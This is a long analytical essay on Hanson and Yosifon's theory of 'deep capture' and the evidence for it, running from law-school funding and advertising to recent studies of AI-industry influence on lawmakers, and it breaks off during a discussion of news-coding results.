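# Deep capture and the AI industry: Hanson and Yosifon's thesis and the evidence for it

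## What Hanson and Yosifon meant by deep capture

Deep capture is a term from legal theory for the influence that powerful groups exert, in their own interest and usually unnoticed, over the institutions and beliefs that help keep them powerful. The legal scholars Jon Hanson and David Yosifon introduced it in *The Situation* (2003), an article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. It extends the older idea of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. Hanson and Yosifon called this familiar kind "shallow capture". In their view, business influence extends well beyond agencies to almost any institution with some say over wealth and power, and to what ordinary people take for granted about themselves.

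Hanson and Yosifon drew their examples from industries such as tobacco, cars and telecommunications. Critics of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry now make related claims about its influence on lawmakers, academics and journalists, though mostly under other names. Some write about cultural capture, in which regulators adopt an industry's views through shared identity, status or social ties. Others write about epistemic capture, in which an industry influences how knowledge is produced and spread. Whether any of this amounts to deep capture depends on how much the term covers, which Hanson and Yosifon left partly unsettled.

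### Stigler and the beekeepers

For a long time economists told governments what they ought to do and assumed that governments would listen. George Stigler, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, noticed that governments had ignored economists for two centuries on questions like free trade, so he decided to study what states actually do. He did much of this work with Claire Friedland, and the results cast doubt on the belief that regulation protects the public. As Hanson and Yosifon retell it, the regulation of electricity rates helped large commercial customers instead of households, and federal reviews of the prospectuses for new securities held back competition and raised the public's costs. By 1971 Stigler had concluded that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and it works mainly for their benefit.

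Stigler's explanation was the difference in numbers between beekeepers and honey buyers. Only about 70,000 people kept bees in the United States, concentrated in a few western states, and they had their own federal programme. Millions of people occasionally bought honey. The beekeepers could organise, raise money for lobbying and keep each other informed far more easily than the buyers could. They also had more reason to, since Stigler reckoned that each beekeeper gained hundreds of times as much from the programme as each taxpayer lost. Because there are so many taxpayers, their total loss can still exceed the total gain, which is why economists of this school call such regulation inefficient. The theory assumes that officials also act in their own interest, so a regulator who hopes for a well-paid job in the industry later has a reason not to antagonise it now.

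Hanson and Yosifon accept most of this. They praise Stigler for ignoring what regulators said about their motives and looking at the pressures on them instead. But they complain that he didn't look beyond the agencies, and that the economists who followed him went back to explaining capture by the selfishness of individual officials. That made the theory look too cynical, since many officials seem to be trying to serve the public, and often act more on their ideological beliefs than on narrow self-interest.

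### Disposition and situation

Their alternative comes from social psychology and distinguishes disposition from situation. A person's disposition is the character, preferences and choices that we usually cite to explain what they did. The situation is whatever else influenced them and is easy to overlook. It includes influences outside the person (the exterior situation), such as how a seller frames information or where a supermarket shelves a product, and influences within their own thinking (the interior situation), such as mental shortcuts and unrecognised motives. Psychologists call the tendency to overrate disposition and underrate situation the fundamental attribution error. Hanson and Yosifon call the general habit dispositionism, and they regard the "rational actor" of economics, who chooses whatever best satisfies a stable set of preferences, as its formal version.

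One of their main illustrations is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, in which ordinary volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to continue. People who hear about the experiments tend to feel sure they would have refused. Hanson and Yosifon think markets put all of us in a similar position, with large businesses in the role of the experimenter.

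Hanson and Yosifon set out the psychology in a separate article, *The Situational Character* (2004). They drew on social, cognitive, behavioural and neural psychology to argue that legal theorists should abandon the rational actor altogether, and they criticised "behavioralist" scholars, who add some psychological findings to legal theory, for not going far enough. Yosifon (2006) later condensed the argument in *Resisting Deep Capture*, an article on junk-food advertising. People take in only a small part of what goes on around them, so they rely on rules of thumb, which serve them well but err in predictable ways. They mostly notice themselves acting and deciding, so they attribute their conduct to their own choices unless something as obvious as a gun to the head explains it. They also want to think well of themselves, and of the groups and social systems they belong to, and they sift information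 accordingly while believing that they reason fairly. They often misread bodily drives too, for example by taking hunger as a sign that they need food. According to the research Yosifon cites, the drop in blood sugar that accompanies hunger is the body preparing for a meal it expects, so a company that keeps food constantly in view may be causing some of the hunger that its products satisfy.

The 2004 article is about the human actor, and its abstract mentions deep capture only in citing the title of the 2003 article. But it supplies a premise that the thesis needs. If people cannot see much of what influences them, whoever controls a setting can influence them without their noticing, as psychologists routinely do in experiments. People also want to think well of their own social system, which gives them a reason to resist evidence that it serves someone else. The experiments show that people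 are open to such influence, but not that companies have used it to change what a whole society believes.

### Galileo and the astronomers

Hanson and Yosifon use Galileo to show how far capture might go. In 1633 he knelt before the Inquisition and renounced the view that the Earth moves around the Sun, declaring that he did so with a sincere heart. He was a famous scientist whose findings could confirm or undermine what the Church taught, but he was not a regulator and held no official authority in the state or the Church. He published many of his findings in Italian instead of Latin so that laymen would read them.

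Hence the first extension of Stigler: any person or institution able to affect the distribution of wealth and power is worth capturing. Regulators are special only in that people already worry about them. Hanson and Yosifon infer that other institutions will be at least as vulnerable, since nobody built them with capture in mind, much as a farmer who had never heard of foxes would leave the henhouse open. (This goes a little far. Universities have tenure, and newspapers try to keep advertising apart from editing, for something like this reason.)

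The other extension concerns belief. Hanson and Yosifon count "the way that people think and the way that they think they think" among the targets of capture. Galileo recanted under threat and presumably went on thinking what he had thought before, so the Church had captured little more than his conduct. Hanson and Yosifon liken him at that point to an agency controlled by an airline industry. The Catholic astronomers who sincerely believed that the Sun went round the Earth are a better example of captured belief. They had learned it in seminary as part of a larger set of truths, and much of what they saw and heard afterwards reinforced it, so nobody had to threaten them. Hanson and Yosifon argue that a regulator's sincerity is therefore no evidence of independence.

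In Hanson and Yosifon's account, people can be captured and still be sincere. This answers the complaint that capture theory is too cynical, but it also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the thesis.

Hanson and Yosifon define deep capture as the "disproportionate and self-serving influence" of powerful groups over every part of the situation, exterior or interior, that makes a real difference to whether those groups keep and extend their power. The definition explicitly includes features that "purport to be, and that we experience as, independent, volitional, and benign". Examples could include an expert's report or a shopper's sense of having freely chosen a brand.

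### The hypothesis about corporations

The definition would fit any powerful group, and Hanson and Yosifon suggest in a footnote that the theory also applies to power along lines of gender, race and age. Their hypothesis, however, is that large corporations have the means to capture beliefs, benefit from one belief in particular, and therefore promote it.

Hanson and Yosifon's case that corporations have the means for deep capture begins with money. Markets move resources to whoever will pay most for them, and what buyers will pay depends on how much money they have. Influence is a resource too, so on this argument the richest buyers end up with most of it. Like the beekeepers, corporations also share an aim, profit, even while they compete. Two brands may compete for the eye-level shelf in a supermarket, but both benefit from background music that makes shoppers buy more. Competition has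 also made companies expert at advertising, lobbying and public relations. And much of the public feels it has a stake in their success. In 2002 President George W. Bush said that about 80 million Americans owned stock, directly or through pension plans. Hanson and Yosifon grant that unions, churches, trial lawyers and others compete for influence too, but leave comparing them with corporations for later work.

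Most of the thesis depends on the claim that corporations gain from people's belief in dispositionism. Suppose that people buy things because of stable preferences that only they can know. Then a free market is the best way to satisfy those preferences, and a company's profit is a sign that it has done so. If a product makes its buyers ill, they presumably accepted the risk. A regulator who steps in interferes with their choice and has to show that the market failed in a specific way, for instance because buyers lacked information. Even then, a defender of the market can reply that imperfect regulation may be worse than an imperfect market. Dispositionism also protects companies when something goes badly wrong, because people blame a few executives or one firm's culture and leave corporate law alone. Hanson and Yosifon compare consumers to sprinters who cannot see the track, assume that it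 is level, and credit the result to talent and drive.

Hanson and Yosifon do not claim to have proved this step. They ask readers to accept it, or at least suspend disbelief, until it can be defended in a separate article.

Hanson and Yosifon predict that large commercial interests, having both the means and the motive, will act to entrench dispositionism. They argue that this is already happening, mostly unnoticed and with little deliberate planning or coordination. Yosifon describes the mechanism, which he and Hanson call power economics, as a kind of natural selection. Firms that happen upon an effective way to influence customers prosper, and firms that don't use one fail, so the practice spreads whether or not any manager understands why it works.

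Selection explains some of these practices better than others. A good shelf position raises the sales of the company that pays for it. A public belief in personal responsibility helps every company, including those that paid nothing to spread it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Stigler made this point about large groups, and it applies to corporations too. Trade associations and industry-wide publicity, both of which Hanson and Yosifon cite, can get around the problem, but they are deliberate and coordinated. Burger King's slogan "Have it your way!", one of Yosifon's examples, fits an unplanned process better because it promotes dispositionism while selling burgers.

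Yosifon's fullest example is of the deliberate kind. The Center for Consumer Freedom, an advocacy group funded by the food and restaurant industry, ran a print advertisement showing a belt under the words "Common Sense Obesity Warning". The text assured readers that adults are smart enough to decide what to eat and when to move, and warned them about "food cops, bureaucrats, and trial lawyers". It did not mention junk food. Yosifon reasons that corporations would not fund such advertising unless it was working. But companies can misjudge their publicity, so the spending is better evidence of what the industry wanted people to believe than of what they came to believe.

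### How much the term covers

The belt advertisement promotes dispositionism itself, the belief that people's conduct comes from their own free choices. On a strict reading of the thesis, deep capture means companies persuading officials and the public of this belief. Yosifon used the term this way in 2006, as did Hanson and Yosifon in the abstract of their 2003 article, where they describe companies promoting the rational-actor model.

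Their definition is wider than that, and they confirm in a footnote to the same article that they meant it to be. They expect commercial interests to have disproportionate influence over "knowledge" in general, and offer dispositionism as one extremely important example. For other examples, they cite work by Hanson and another legal scholar, Ronald Chen. In *The Illusion of Law*, Chen and Hanson (2004) argue that people interpret the world through "knowledge structures" (categories, schemas and scripts). They also argue that there is a largely unseen competition to shape these structures and that large commercial interests are best suited to win it, which biases law and policy in their favour. On this broad reading, any widespread belief that helps business could be a product of deep capture.

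The two readings treat some AI lobbying differently. If a developer tells legislators that users alone are responsible for what they do with a chatbot, it is promoting dispositionism, which fits either reading. Persuading legislators that safety rules would give China the lead in AI fits only the broad reading, because it promotes a belief about geopolitics. The broad reading covers more of what the industry's critics complain about, but it also covers almost every case in which an industry argues its side and wins, unless whoever applies it takes the word "disproportionate" seriously and shows that the belief succeeded more because of the industry's power than because of the belief's merits.

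James Kwak, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, described a more modest idea, cultural capture, in a 2013 essay and discussed it in an interview with ProMarket, an online economics publication. He wanted to explain why American financial regulators favoured deregulation before the 2008 crisis when many of them probably believed they were doing right. He argues that regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social networks. Like Hanson and Yosifon, Kwak assumes that a captured official may be sincere, and he calls cultural capture "an outcome more than a strategy". But his theory is about regulators and their social ties, and it does not depend on any claim about how the public understands human choice. He also regards it as an addition to Stigler's theory, whereas Hanson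 and Yosifon think Stigler's theory needs to be rebuilt, starting with its psychology. Even Kwak's narrower claim is hard to establish, since he says one cannot determine whether cultural capture was at work in an individual case, and he allows that the financial industry may simply have argued its points well. He thought cultural capture was likely in technology, because people see the industry as the future and because officials tend to accept what special interests tell them on very technical subjects. But he noted that technology companies often face well-funded opponents, such as the telecom companies that fought them over net neutrality.

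## Evidence from law schools and advertising, and the main objections

Hanson and Yosifon thought their hypothesis was too provocative to leave undefended but too broad to defend fully in one article, so they offered a sample of evidence and promised more. In a footnote they admit that they looked for examples that supported their hypothesis and put off considering contrary ones. In many of the examples, regulators, judges and advertisers just talk as if people choose whatever they want. Such remarks show that dispositionism is common in America, which few would dispute, but not who made it common. The more useful evidence concerns people who set out to change what others believed and found someone more trusted to deliver the message.

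### Credible messengers

In the basic version of Milgram's experiment, where a man in a lab coat gave the orders, about 65% of the volunteers continued to the maximum shock of 450 volts. When an ordinary man gave the orders, only 20% did. When two men in lab coats gave contradictory orders, nobody did. Hanson and Yosifon conclude that the credibility of a messenger often matters more than the message. They expect anyone with a stake in an idea to look for a credible messenger, a trusted third party whose independence makes the idea more believable.

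Milgram measured obedience, though, and a volunteer who obeys a scientist hasn't necessarily come to agree with him. The version with two scientists also suggests a limit to this kind of influence. If people stop complying when experts disagree in front of them, an industry would need most of the credible messengers on its side, or would have to keep the public from hearing the others.

Public relations firms describe their work in much the same terms as Hanson and Yosifon do. Burson-Marsteller told prospective clients that it would have their messages "communicated through a credible third party", such as a journalist or a physician. Berman and Company, the firm behind the Center for Consumer Freedom and its belt advertisement, said it commissioned more than a dozen major research projects a year from academics at universities including Chicago and Johns Hopkins. It promised to publicise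 the results so that "the authors' credibility shines in the legislative spotlight". It also recruited people with a reputation for being anti-industry who were willing to repeat a particular message. Like the belt advertisement, this evidence does not show that the firms' methods worked.

Hanson and Yosifon's best-known advertising example is the Marlboro Man. Philip Morris introduced the cowboy in the 1950s to win over men frightened by the first reports on smoking and cancer. Marlboro had been a women's cigarette with the slogan "Mild as May". Hanson and Yosifon point out the irony of using a symbol of independence to sell an addictive product. They also quote a 1973 memorandum in which an R.J. Reynolds employee discussed how smoking might bolster a young person's "fragile, developing self-image", language that does not fit a rational chooser. But a rival company's report on Marlboro's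 success attributed the cowboy's appeal partly to the popularity of Western films. Philip Morris was borrowing an ideal its customers already held, and it is hard to say how much the company added to it.

### The Olin Foundation

The longest case in the article is about law professors. Law and economics analyses legal rules with the tools of economics, usually assuming that people act rationally and asking which rule is most efficient. By 2003 it was the dominant approach to legal policy in American law schools. Over the previous twenty years the John M. Olin Foundation had given leading law schools tens of millions of dollars to promote it. In 1999 Harvard was partway through a four-year, $6 million grant, Chicago through a six-year, $2.5 million grant and Yale through a three-year, $1.9 million grant. In May 2003 Harvard received another $10 million, the largest foundation grant in the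 law school's history. Olin money paid for research centres, journals and workshops, and for fellowships for students who wrote in the field.

The foundation's longtime president, William Simon, had been Treasury Secretary under Nixon and Ford. In a best-selling 1978 book, he urged business to support scholars sympathetic to capitalism with "grants, grants, and more grants in exchange for books, books, and more books". He also wanted companies to stop subsidising university departments that were hostile to capitalism, and to fund media that treated it fairly, with businessmen judging what was fair. The Olin grants typically ran for a few years before the foundation decided whether to renew them. Hanson and Yosifon suspect that this affected what the programmes produced, as economists would expect when any investor pays in stages. They also take the renewals as strong evidence that the foundation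 believed it was getting what it paid for.

As evidence of success, they cite Steven Shavell, the director of Harvard's Olin programme, who had counted appointments at ten top law schools over a decade. Of the 43 appointees, 23 had graduated from Harvard, and ten of those had been Olin fellows. "[W]e're going to have a heck of an impact," Shavell told the *Boston Globe*. But Harvard would have supplied many law professors anyway, and students who hope to become professors are the most likely to seek a research fellowship. Measuring the money's effect would require comparing the fellows with similar students who didn't get a fellowship, and looking at what both groups went on to write.

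The Olin case is good evidence of a well-funded attempt to change academic opinion, but it fits less well with the claim that capture happens mostly unnoticed and with little planning. Simon announced his plan in print. In the 1980s, a curriculum committee at the University of California, Los Angeles, decided that a law and economics programme was using students' need for money to indoctrinate them, and the school dropped it. Simon's complaint that companies funded their own critics is also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis, because they would not have done so if competition reliably led corporations to support the ideas that served them.

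### Chickens and eagles

Supporters of law and economics had a simpler explanation, that the movement succeeded because its ideas were better. Richard Posner, a judge and one of its leaders, measured its success by its rapid growth, its textbooks and its influence on judges and legislation. Hanson and Yosifon reply that this kind of success doesn't prove merit, and they compare chickens with bald eagles to show why. North America has about 70,000 bald eagles, while the United States has, by their estimate, between 1.75 and 2 billion chickens at any moment. There are so many chickens because people like to eat them. Eagles became scarce because people took their food and habitat, poisoned them with pesticides and, in Alaska, killed more than 100,000 of them between 1917 and 1953, when fishermen feared for the salmon.

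The marketplace of ideas may work the same way. If wealthy buyers want a certain kind of theory, universities will produce a lot of it, and its abundance will be evidence of what the buyers want. Hanson and Yosifon add that the field took off in the 1980s, just as the Olin Foundation began to invest heavily in it.

I think this argument shows that Posner can't establish the merit of law and economics by its growth alone. It doesn't show that the field grew only because it was useful to business. A theory can be useful to business and also correct, and some of the demand for law and economics may have come from judges and students who found it helpful.

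John Olin wanted his foundation to spend all its money within a generation of his death, and in 2003 its board was planning to close it by 2005. If law and economics depended on the foundation's grants, it should have shrunk once they stopped. This test is imperfect because by then the field's graduates would have held many of the teaching jobs and could have kept it going without the grants.

### What could count against the thesis

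Hanson and Yosifon concede that the grants do not prove causation, since law and economics might have triumphed without them. They make a similar concession about American culture. In one experiment they cite, students in Kyoto and Michigan described animated underwater scenes they had watched. The two groups mentioned the most prominent fish about equally often, but the Japanese students referred to its surroundings over 60% more. In another, students in Hong Kong who had just seen Western images, such as a cowboy, explained events more by disposition than students who had seen Eastern images, such as a dragon. So dispositionism varies with culture, and something must cause the variation.

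Hanson and Yosifon argue that business promotes individualism, but they grant that there is "almost certainly some truth" in the opposite view, that individualism helped American business to prosper. They say that this individualism seems to have arisen without much obvious encouragement from large companies, and suggest that the frontier had a lot to do with it. That leaves their claim that companies deepened an existing belief. Testing this claim would require evidence of how the belief changed over time, which the article does not provide.

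A harder problem is how Hanson and Yosifon treat evidence that seems to contradict them. In 2001 Michael Powell, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said in a speech that markets serve consumers best and that rules made in consumers' name can end up hurting them. Stigler might have said the same, and someone looking for shallow capture could take it as a sign that Powell was independent. Hanson and Yosifon write that it strikes them as "evidence of deep capture". They do have ordinary evidence of industry influence at the commission. Over about nine months, its officials held more than seventy closed-door meetings with the top broadcasters and five with two major consumer groups. But the speech can't support their claim, because if a regulator who protects an industry is captured, and one who sincerely wants to deregulate it is captured more deeply, few regulators could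 ever show that they were free.

One of Hanson and Yosifon's few predictions is that dispositionism will grow in Asia as Western corporations expand there, which researchers could check. But they add that corporations might promote other worldviews wherever those work better, so a failed prediction wouldn't refute the thesis either.

Some findings should still count against the thesis, such as evidence that scholars with business funding write much what they would have written without it, or that officials adopt pro-market beliefs at the expense of the firms they regulate. Something like the second happened in the 1970s and 1980s. Wallach recounts in *What Is Regulatory Capture?* how American regulators who had accepted the academic critique of capture dismantled rules that shielded airlines, truckers and telephone companies from competition. The industries put up surprisingly little resistance,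 and the public got cheaper flights and calls. Hanson and Yosifon could reply that deregulation suited big business as a whole, but they would need to show that it did.

The thesis also applies to Hanson and Yosifon, who accept that "we are all" dispositionists to some degree. Hanson taught at Harvard, the Harvard Law School Summer Research Fund supported the article, and they presented it at a law and economics workshop at Michigan, another school on their list of Olin recipients. The capture of law schools evidently left room for dissent. If outside demand can explain why Posner's ideas spread, it can also explain why a critique of corporations appeals to other readers, so one still has to judge Posner's ideas and the critique on their merits.

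Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set out what it would take to prove capture of the ordinary kind. They had noticed how many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on captured regulators without much evidence. In their view, anyone who alleges capture should do the following:

- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
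- show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the change.

Evidence that an industry benefited is not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will nearly always find some.

The Olin case provides good evidence of intent, because Simon was candid about his aims, but it is weak on the public interest, because Hanson and Yosifon leave for later work the question of how dispositionism serves corporations at the public's expense. Unplanned capture would automatically fail the test, since nobody intends it. That is partly a result of how the test is designed, and Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring intent may cause them to miss real cases. Wallach observes that hardly any case meets their standard without controversy.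 Moss and Carpenter still take seriously both Kwak's cultural capture and the economist Luigi Zingales's argument that business interests capture academic economists in their concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*.

Wallach is more suspicious of any talk of capture. He argues that a charge of capture lets the accuser dismiss anyone who disagrees as a tool of special interests, "whether knowing or unconscious". He also complains that one contributor's data could not show whether business had used illegitimate influence or simply won the argument. Both complaints apply more strongly to deep capture, because the people captured are supposed to be unaware of it.

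### The judges' economics course

A better test would follow the same people before and after they encountered business-funded ideas. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) does this with American federal judges. From 1976 to 1998, the legal scholar Henry Manne's Law and Economics Center ran an intensive two-week economics course for them at a beachside hotel, with all expenses paid. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. Manne recalled that he stressed antitrust law when he asked eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, and that all eleven gave it.

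The course also drew credibility from the people who taught and praised it. Its lecturers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg was among the judges who praised it. But the teaching was less politically balanced than the list of lecturers suggests. George Priest, who taught in the course regularly, recalled that Manne kept the liberal economists to safe topics, and remarked that a liberal teaching supply and demand "is hardly dangerous".

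Judges who choose to study economics may differ from those who don't, so Ash and colleagues left out judges who never attended the course. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court, in the same year, who attended at a different time. The comparison is more reliable because courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Judges also had limited control over when they attended, because the course was often oversubscribed and admitted applicants in the order they applied. The data covered about 200,000 appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences.

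After the course, appeals judges used more economic language in their opinions and became 16 or 17 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was larger for non-drug crimes, and too small to distinguish from chance for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues connect this difference to the views of instructors like Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs.

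The result on agencies is the most relevant to capture, but it also has the clearest weakness. In the main analysis, judges' votes were already shifting in the three years before they attended. Under several reasonable changes to the method, this earlier shift disappears and the effect of the course remains. Still, Ash and colleagues can't rule out that some judges signed up because their views were already changing. The effect of the course disappears if each case gets equal weight, instead of each year a judge spent on the bench. The design also measures only short-run effects on judges who wanted to attend at some point.

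Even so, this is much stronger evidence than Shavell's count. It suggests that teaching paid for largely by business changed how officials decided cases, in a direction that many businesses would welcome. It is less clear whether this was deep capture. The judges knew they were studying economics, and the *Washington Post* reported the corporate funding in 1980. Ash and colleagues think the course worked because economics is a rigorous discipline whose practitioners can't simply say what a sponsor wants, which is close to saying that the course persuaded judges on its merits. They did not measure dispositionism. The harsher sentences are at least consistent with it, since the economic theory of deterrence treats an offender as someone who weighs the likely punishment against the gain, but those sentences did little for the companies that funded the course.

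### Yosifon's remedy

If companies influence people without their noticing, giving people more information may not help much. In 2006, Yosifon proposed removing some of that influence by banning junk-food advertising to children. He borrowed his opening argument from Justice Clarence Thomas, who had agreed when the Supreme Court struck down some of Massachusetts's restrictions on tobacco advertising in 2001. Thomas pointed out that fast-food companies openly target children, that there was considerable evidence they had changed what children eat, and that eating habits formed in childhood tend to last. He meant this as a warning about where restrictions like those on tobacco advertising could lead, but Yosifon thought it was an excellent case for a ban.

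Yosifon argued that an effective ban would also have to limit advertising to adults substantially, so in practice it would cover nearly all junk-food advertising. That brings it into conflict with the First Amendment's protection of commercial speech. He replied that the courts' doctrine on such speech relies on the dispositionist picture of the consumer that he and Hanson reject, and that a ban could survive once judges adopted a more realistic one.

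But legislators would have to pass the ban and judges would have to uphold it, and Hanson and Yosifon count both among the deeply captured. Children may be the easiest place to start, since even strong defenders of consumer choice seldom claim that a six-year-old weighs the risks of a sugary cereal. The ban also requires much less proof than the thesis, because a legislator who believed that the advertisements make children eat badly could vote for it without any view about who shaped the public's idea of human nature.

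## Interviews, hearings and news coverage on AI policy

### How the idea reached AI policy

Hanson and Yosifon's idea reached AI policy through other people's work, which left out most of its psychology. The main link is *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, in which Shapiro (2012), a law professor at Wake Forest University, tried to explain how an agency can end up serving an industry even when its staff want to protect the public.

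Officials hear mostly from industry, so the industry's view of a problem comes to mind most easily. Shapiro calls this information capture and cites a study of 39 Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollutants. Businesses filed an average of 81% of the comments on each rule. Before the agency published a proposal, they had contacted it informally 84 times per rule, compared with 0.7 times for public interest groups. About 83% of the changes that the agency then made weakened the rule. But other studies found no such effect, and Shapiro calls the evidence mixed.

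Shapiro uses "deep capture" for something else, and credits the term to Hanson and Yosifon. In Shapiro's account, conservative funders and businesses spent heavily to strengthen people's habit of explaining conduct by free choice, which made the public sceptical of regulation. This matches the strict reading of the thesis, except that Shapiro describes a deliberate campaign and Hanson and Yosifon thought deep capture needed little planning. The evidence is mainly about money. By one estimate, right-wing think tanks received $295 million between 2003 and 2005, and left-wing ones $75 million. As with the belt advertisement, the spending doesn't show what the public came to believe.

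Shapiro expected a crisis to weaken the habit, because it forces people to notice what companies have done. Congress did pass new financial rules after the 2008 crash. But after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the largest oil spill in American history, attempts to legislate on deepwater drilling failed in the Senate. Shapiro concluded that not every crisis is enough, which means the theory fits either outcome.

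*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier research into epistemic capture and regulatory capture and credits Shapiro for the division, but Shapiro does not use the term epistemic capture. Shapiro's nearest equivalent, information capture, refers to the information that reaches regulators, whereas Birhane and colleagues use epistemic capture to mean influence over universities and the media. The paper leaves out dispositionism and does not cite Hanson and Yosifon.

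Two other studies of AI policy do not either. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites Shapiro on agenda-setting and agency budgets, and takes its account of cultural capture largely from Kwak. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) builds on the political theorists Steven Lukes and Langdon Winner. None of these researchers set out to test the thesis, so their findings can support or weaken it only indirectly.

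Lukes argued that power has a third face. Besides winning open disputes and keeping issues off the agenda, the powerful can shape what other people want, so that no dispute arises. *Regulatory capture's third face of power* (Li, 2023) applied this idea to regulation. Wei and colleagues cite the article, as do Birhane and colleagues, and Li's *Technology, Regulation, and Capture* lists the AI Now Institute's report *Confronting Tech Power* among the later works that used it. The third face is much closer to deep capture than information capture is, although Li's case was international trade, not AI.

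### How officials came to agree

Li studied digital trade clauses in international trade agreements. These clauses would have spared technology companies from dealing with many different national laws on handling data, including laws requiring local storage. From 2015 to 2017, Li had worked for the US Trade Representative, the government's trade negotiator, scheduling meetings for the office's general counsel. Dayen (2023) reports that she later called the lobbyists she had met there, who were happy to explain their strategies. Her research drew on 33 interviews, six months of fieldwork, and communications she obtained through public records requests.

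At first the officials had no agenda on data or digital trade. According to Li, lobbyists worked their way into the network of people who made trade policy and presented their own aims as part of the public interest, without needing to bribe or threaten anyone. Officials came to see digital trade as a natural extension of normal trade policy, and wrote that idea into their research and law. Li calls the result a "veneer of consensus", which kept other interests and options out of view.

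Of the four studies, this one comes closest to observing officials' beliefs, since Li had documents from the time as well as people's recollections. But the lobbyists may have exaggerated their success, because they sell their influence for a living.

The consensus did not last. *Research from Wendy Li Featured in New York Times Op-Ed* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2023) reports that in late 2023 the trade representative, Katherine Tai, told the World Trade Organization that the United States no longer supported a digital trade proposal it had once led. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, blamed the reversal on an advocacy group called Rethink Trade. It also denied that "Big Tech" was behind the rules, which it said mattered to companies of every size. Each side therefore accuses the other of misleading officials. The reversal doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind,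 since Tai could have overruled officials who still held the old view. But if a few years of opposition did undo the officials' belief, it was never as deep as the astronomers' faith in a motionless Earth.

The closest evidence for AI comes from people who watch officials at work. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with researchers and civil society experts in the United States. One interviewee was a current congressional staffer and another a former one. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

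Experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering the problems and solutions that officials consider, in 15 interviews. They mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying in 13, influence through academics in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9. These numbers are based on other people's impressions of policymakers, and the list may have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues also chose their experts partly for convenience, so the proportions may not hold for the field as a whole.

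The experts' descriptions are more useful than the counts. They said companies regularly told policymakers that the United States could win an "arms race" with China only if it avoided regulating AI. In seven interviews, experts worried that officials defer to technical or social status, and one spoke of politicians who want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". This deference resembles what Kwak described in finance, but none of the experts suggested that regulators identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought they had with banks.

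Some companies also urged officials to regulate particular uses of AI, or the businesses that deploy it, instead of general-purpose models. One researcher complained that when police or armies use a model, its developer denies any connection with the problem. This is the closest the interviews come to dispositionism, because it places responsibility on the user. But the user is often another company or a government agency, and a supplier can dispute liability with its customers without either side holding a theory of free choice.

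Like Carpenter and Moss, Wei and colleagues use the term "capture" only when influence leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think American policy on general-purpose AI had reached that point. The condition is hard to apply, however, because the interviewees between them named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but some experts also wanted innovation, competitiveness or legal certainty.

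### Public statements in the Senate and the press

Leach studied six hearings on "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the statements into themes and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses voiced and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that its development serves American values and interests. The senators' public statements may differ from what they thought.

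In Leach's most telling example, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

Other examples do not show who influenced whom. Leach quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons also raised the danger of AI that reinforces Chinese Communist values, before Dally or the other executive whom Leach quotes on foreign rivals had testified. The senators may have picked up these ideas from companies earlier, or the companies may have been telling the senators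 what the senators already believed.

Blumenthal's remarks on a pause in AI development are similarly ambiguous. He said he didn't think it would happen, and compared AI to a gold rush with too few law enforcers. Leach reads this as expressing a belief in inevitability that discourages serious regulation. It could also be a simple forecast, and his complaint about too few law enforcers is not an argument for leaving the industry alone.

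Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry". Yet only eight of the 21 witnesses in the appendix are labelled solely "tech industry". The others included a state election official, media executives, former AI company employees, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Russell told senators that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, so the belief in huge benefits was not confined to people selling AI. Leach regards such claims as hype, but AI systems have become far more capable since these hearings, and a senator who expected large benefits may have been right.

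Birhane and colleagues studied officials less directly, through news reports of what companies and governments had said and done. They analysed 100 articles, 25 drawn at random from their team's own collection and 75 from Reuters coverage around three global AI summits and the final negotiations on the European Union's AI Act. Two researchers checked each article against a list that eventually contained 27 mechanisms of capture. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles, all from Reuters, had none.

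The totals depend heavily on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the team's own collection but in 3% of the Reuters articles. The revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24% of the team's collection and 5% of the Reuters articles. The coding also required considerable judgment. Before discussing their answers, the two coders had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

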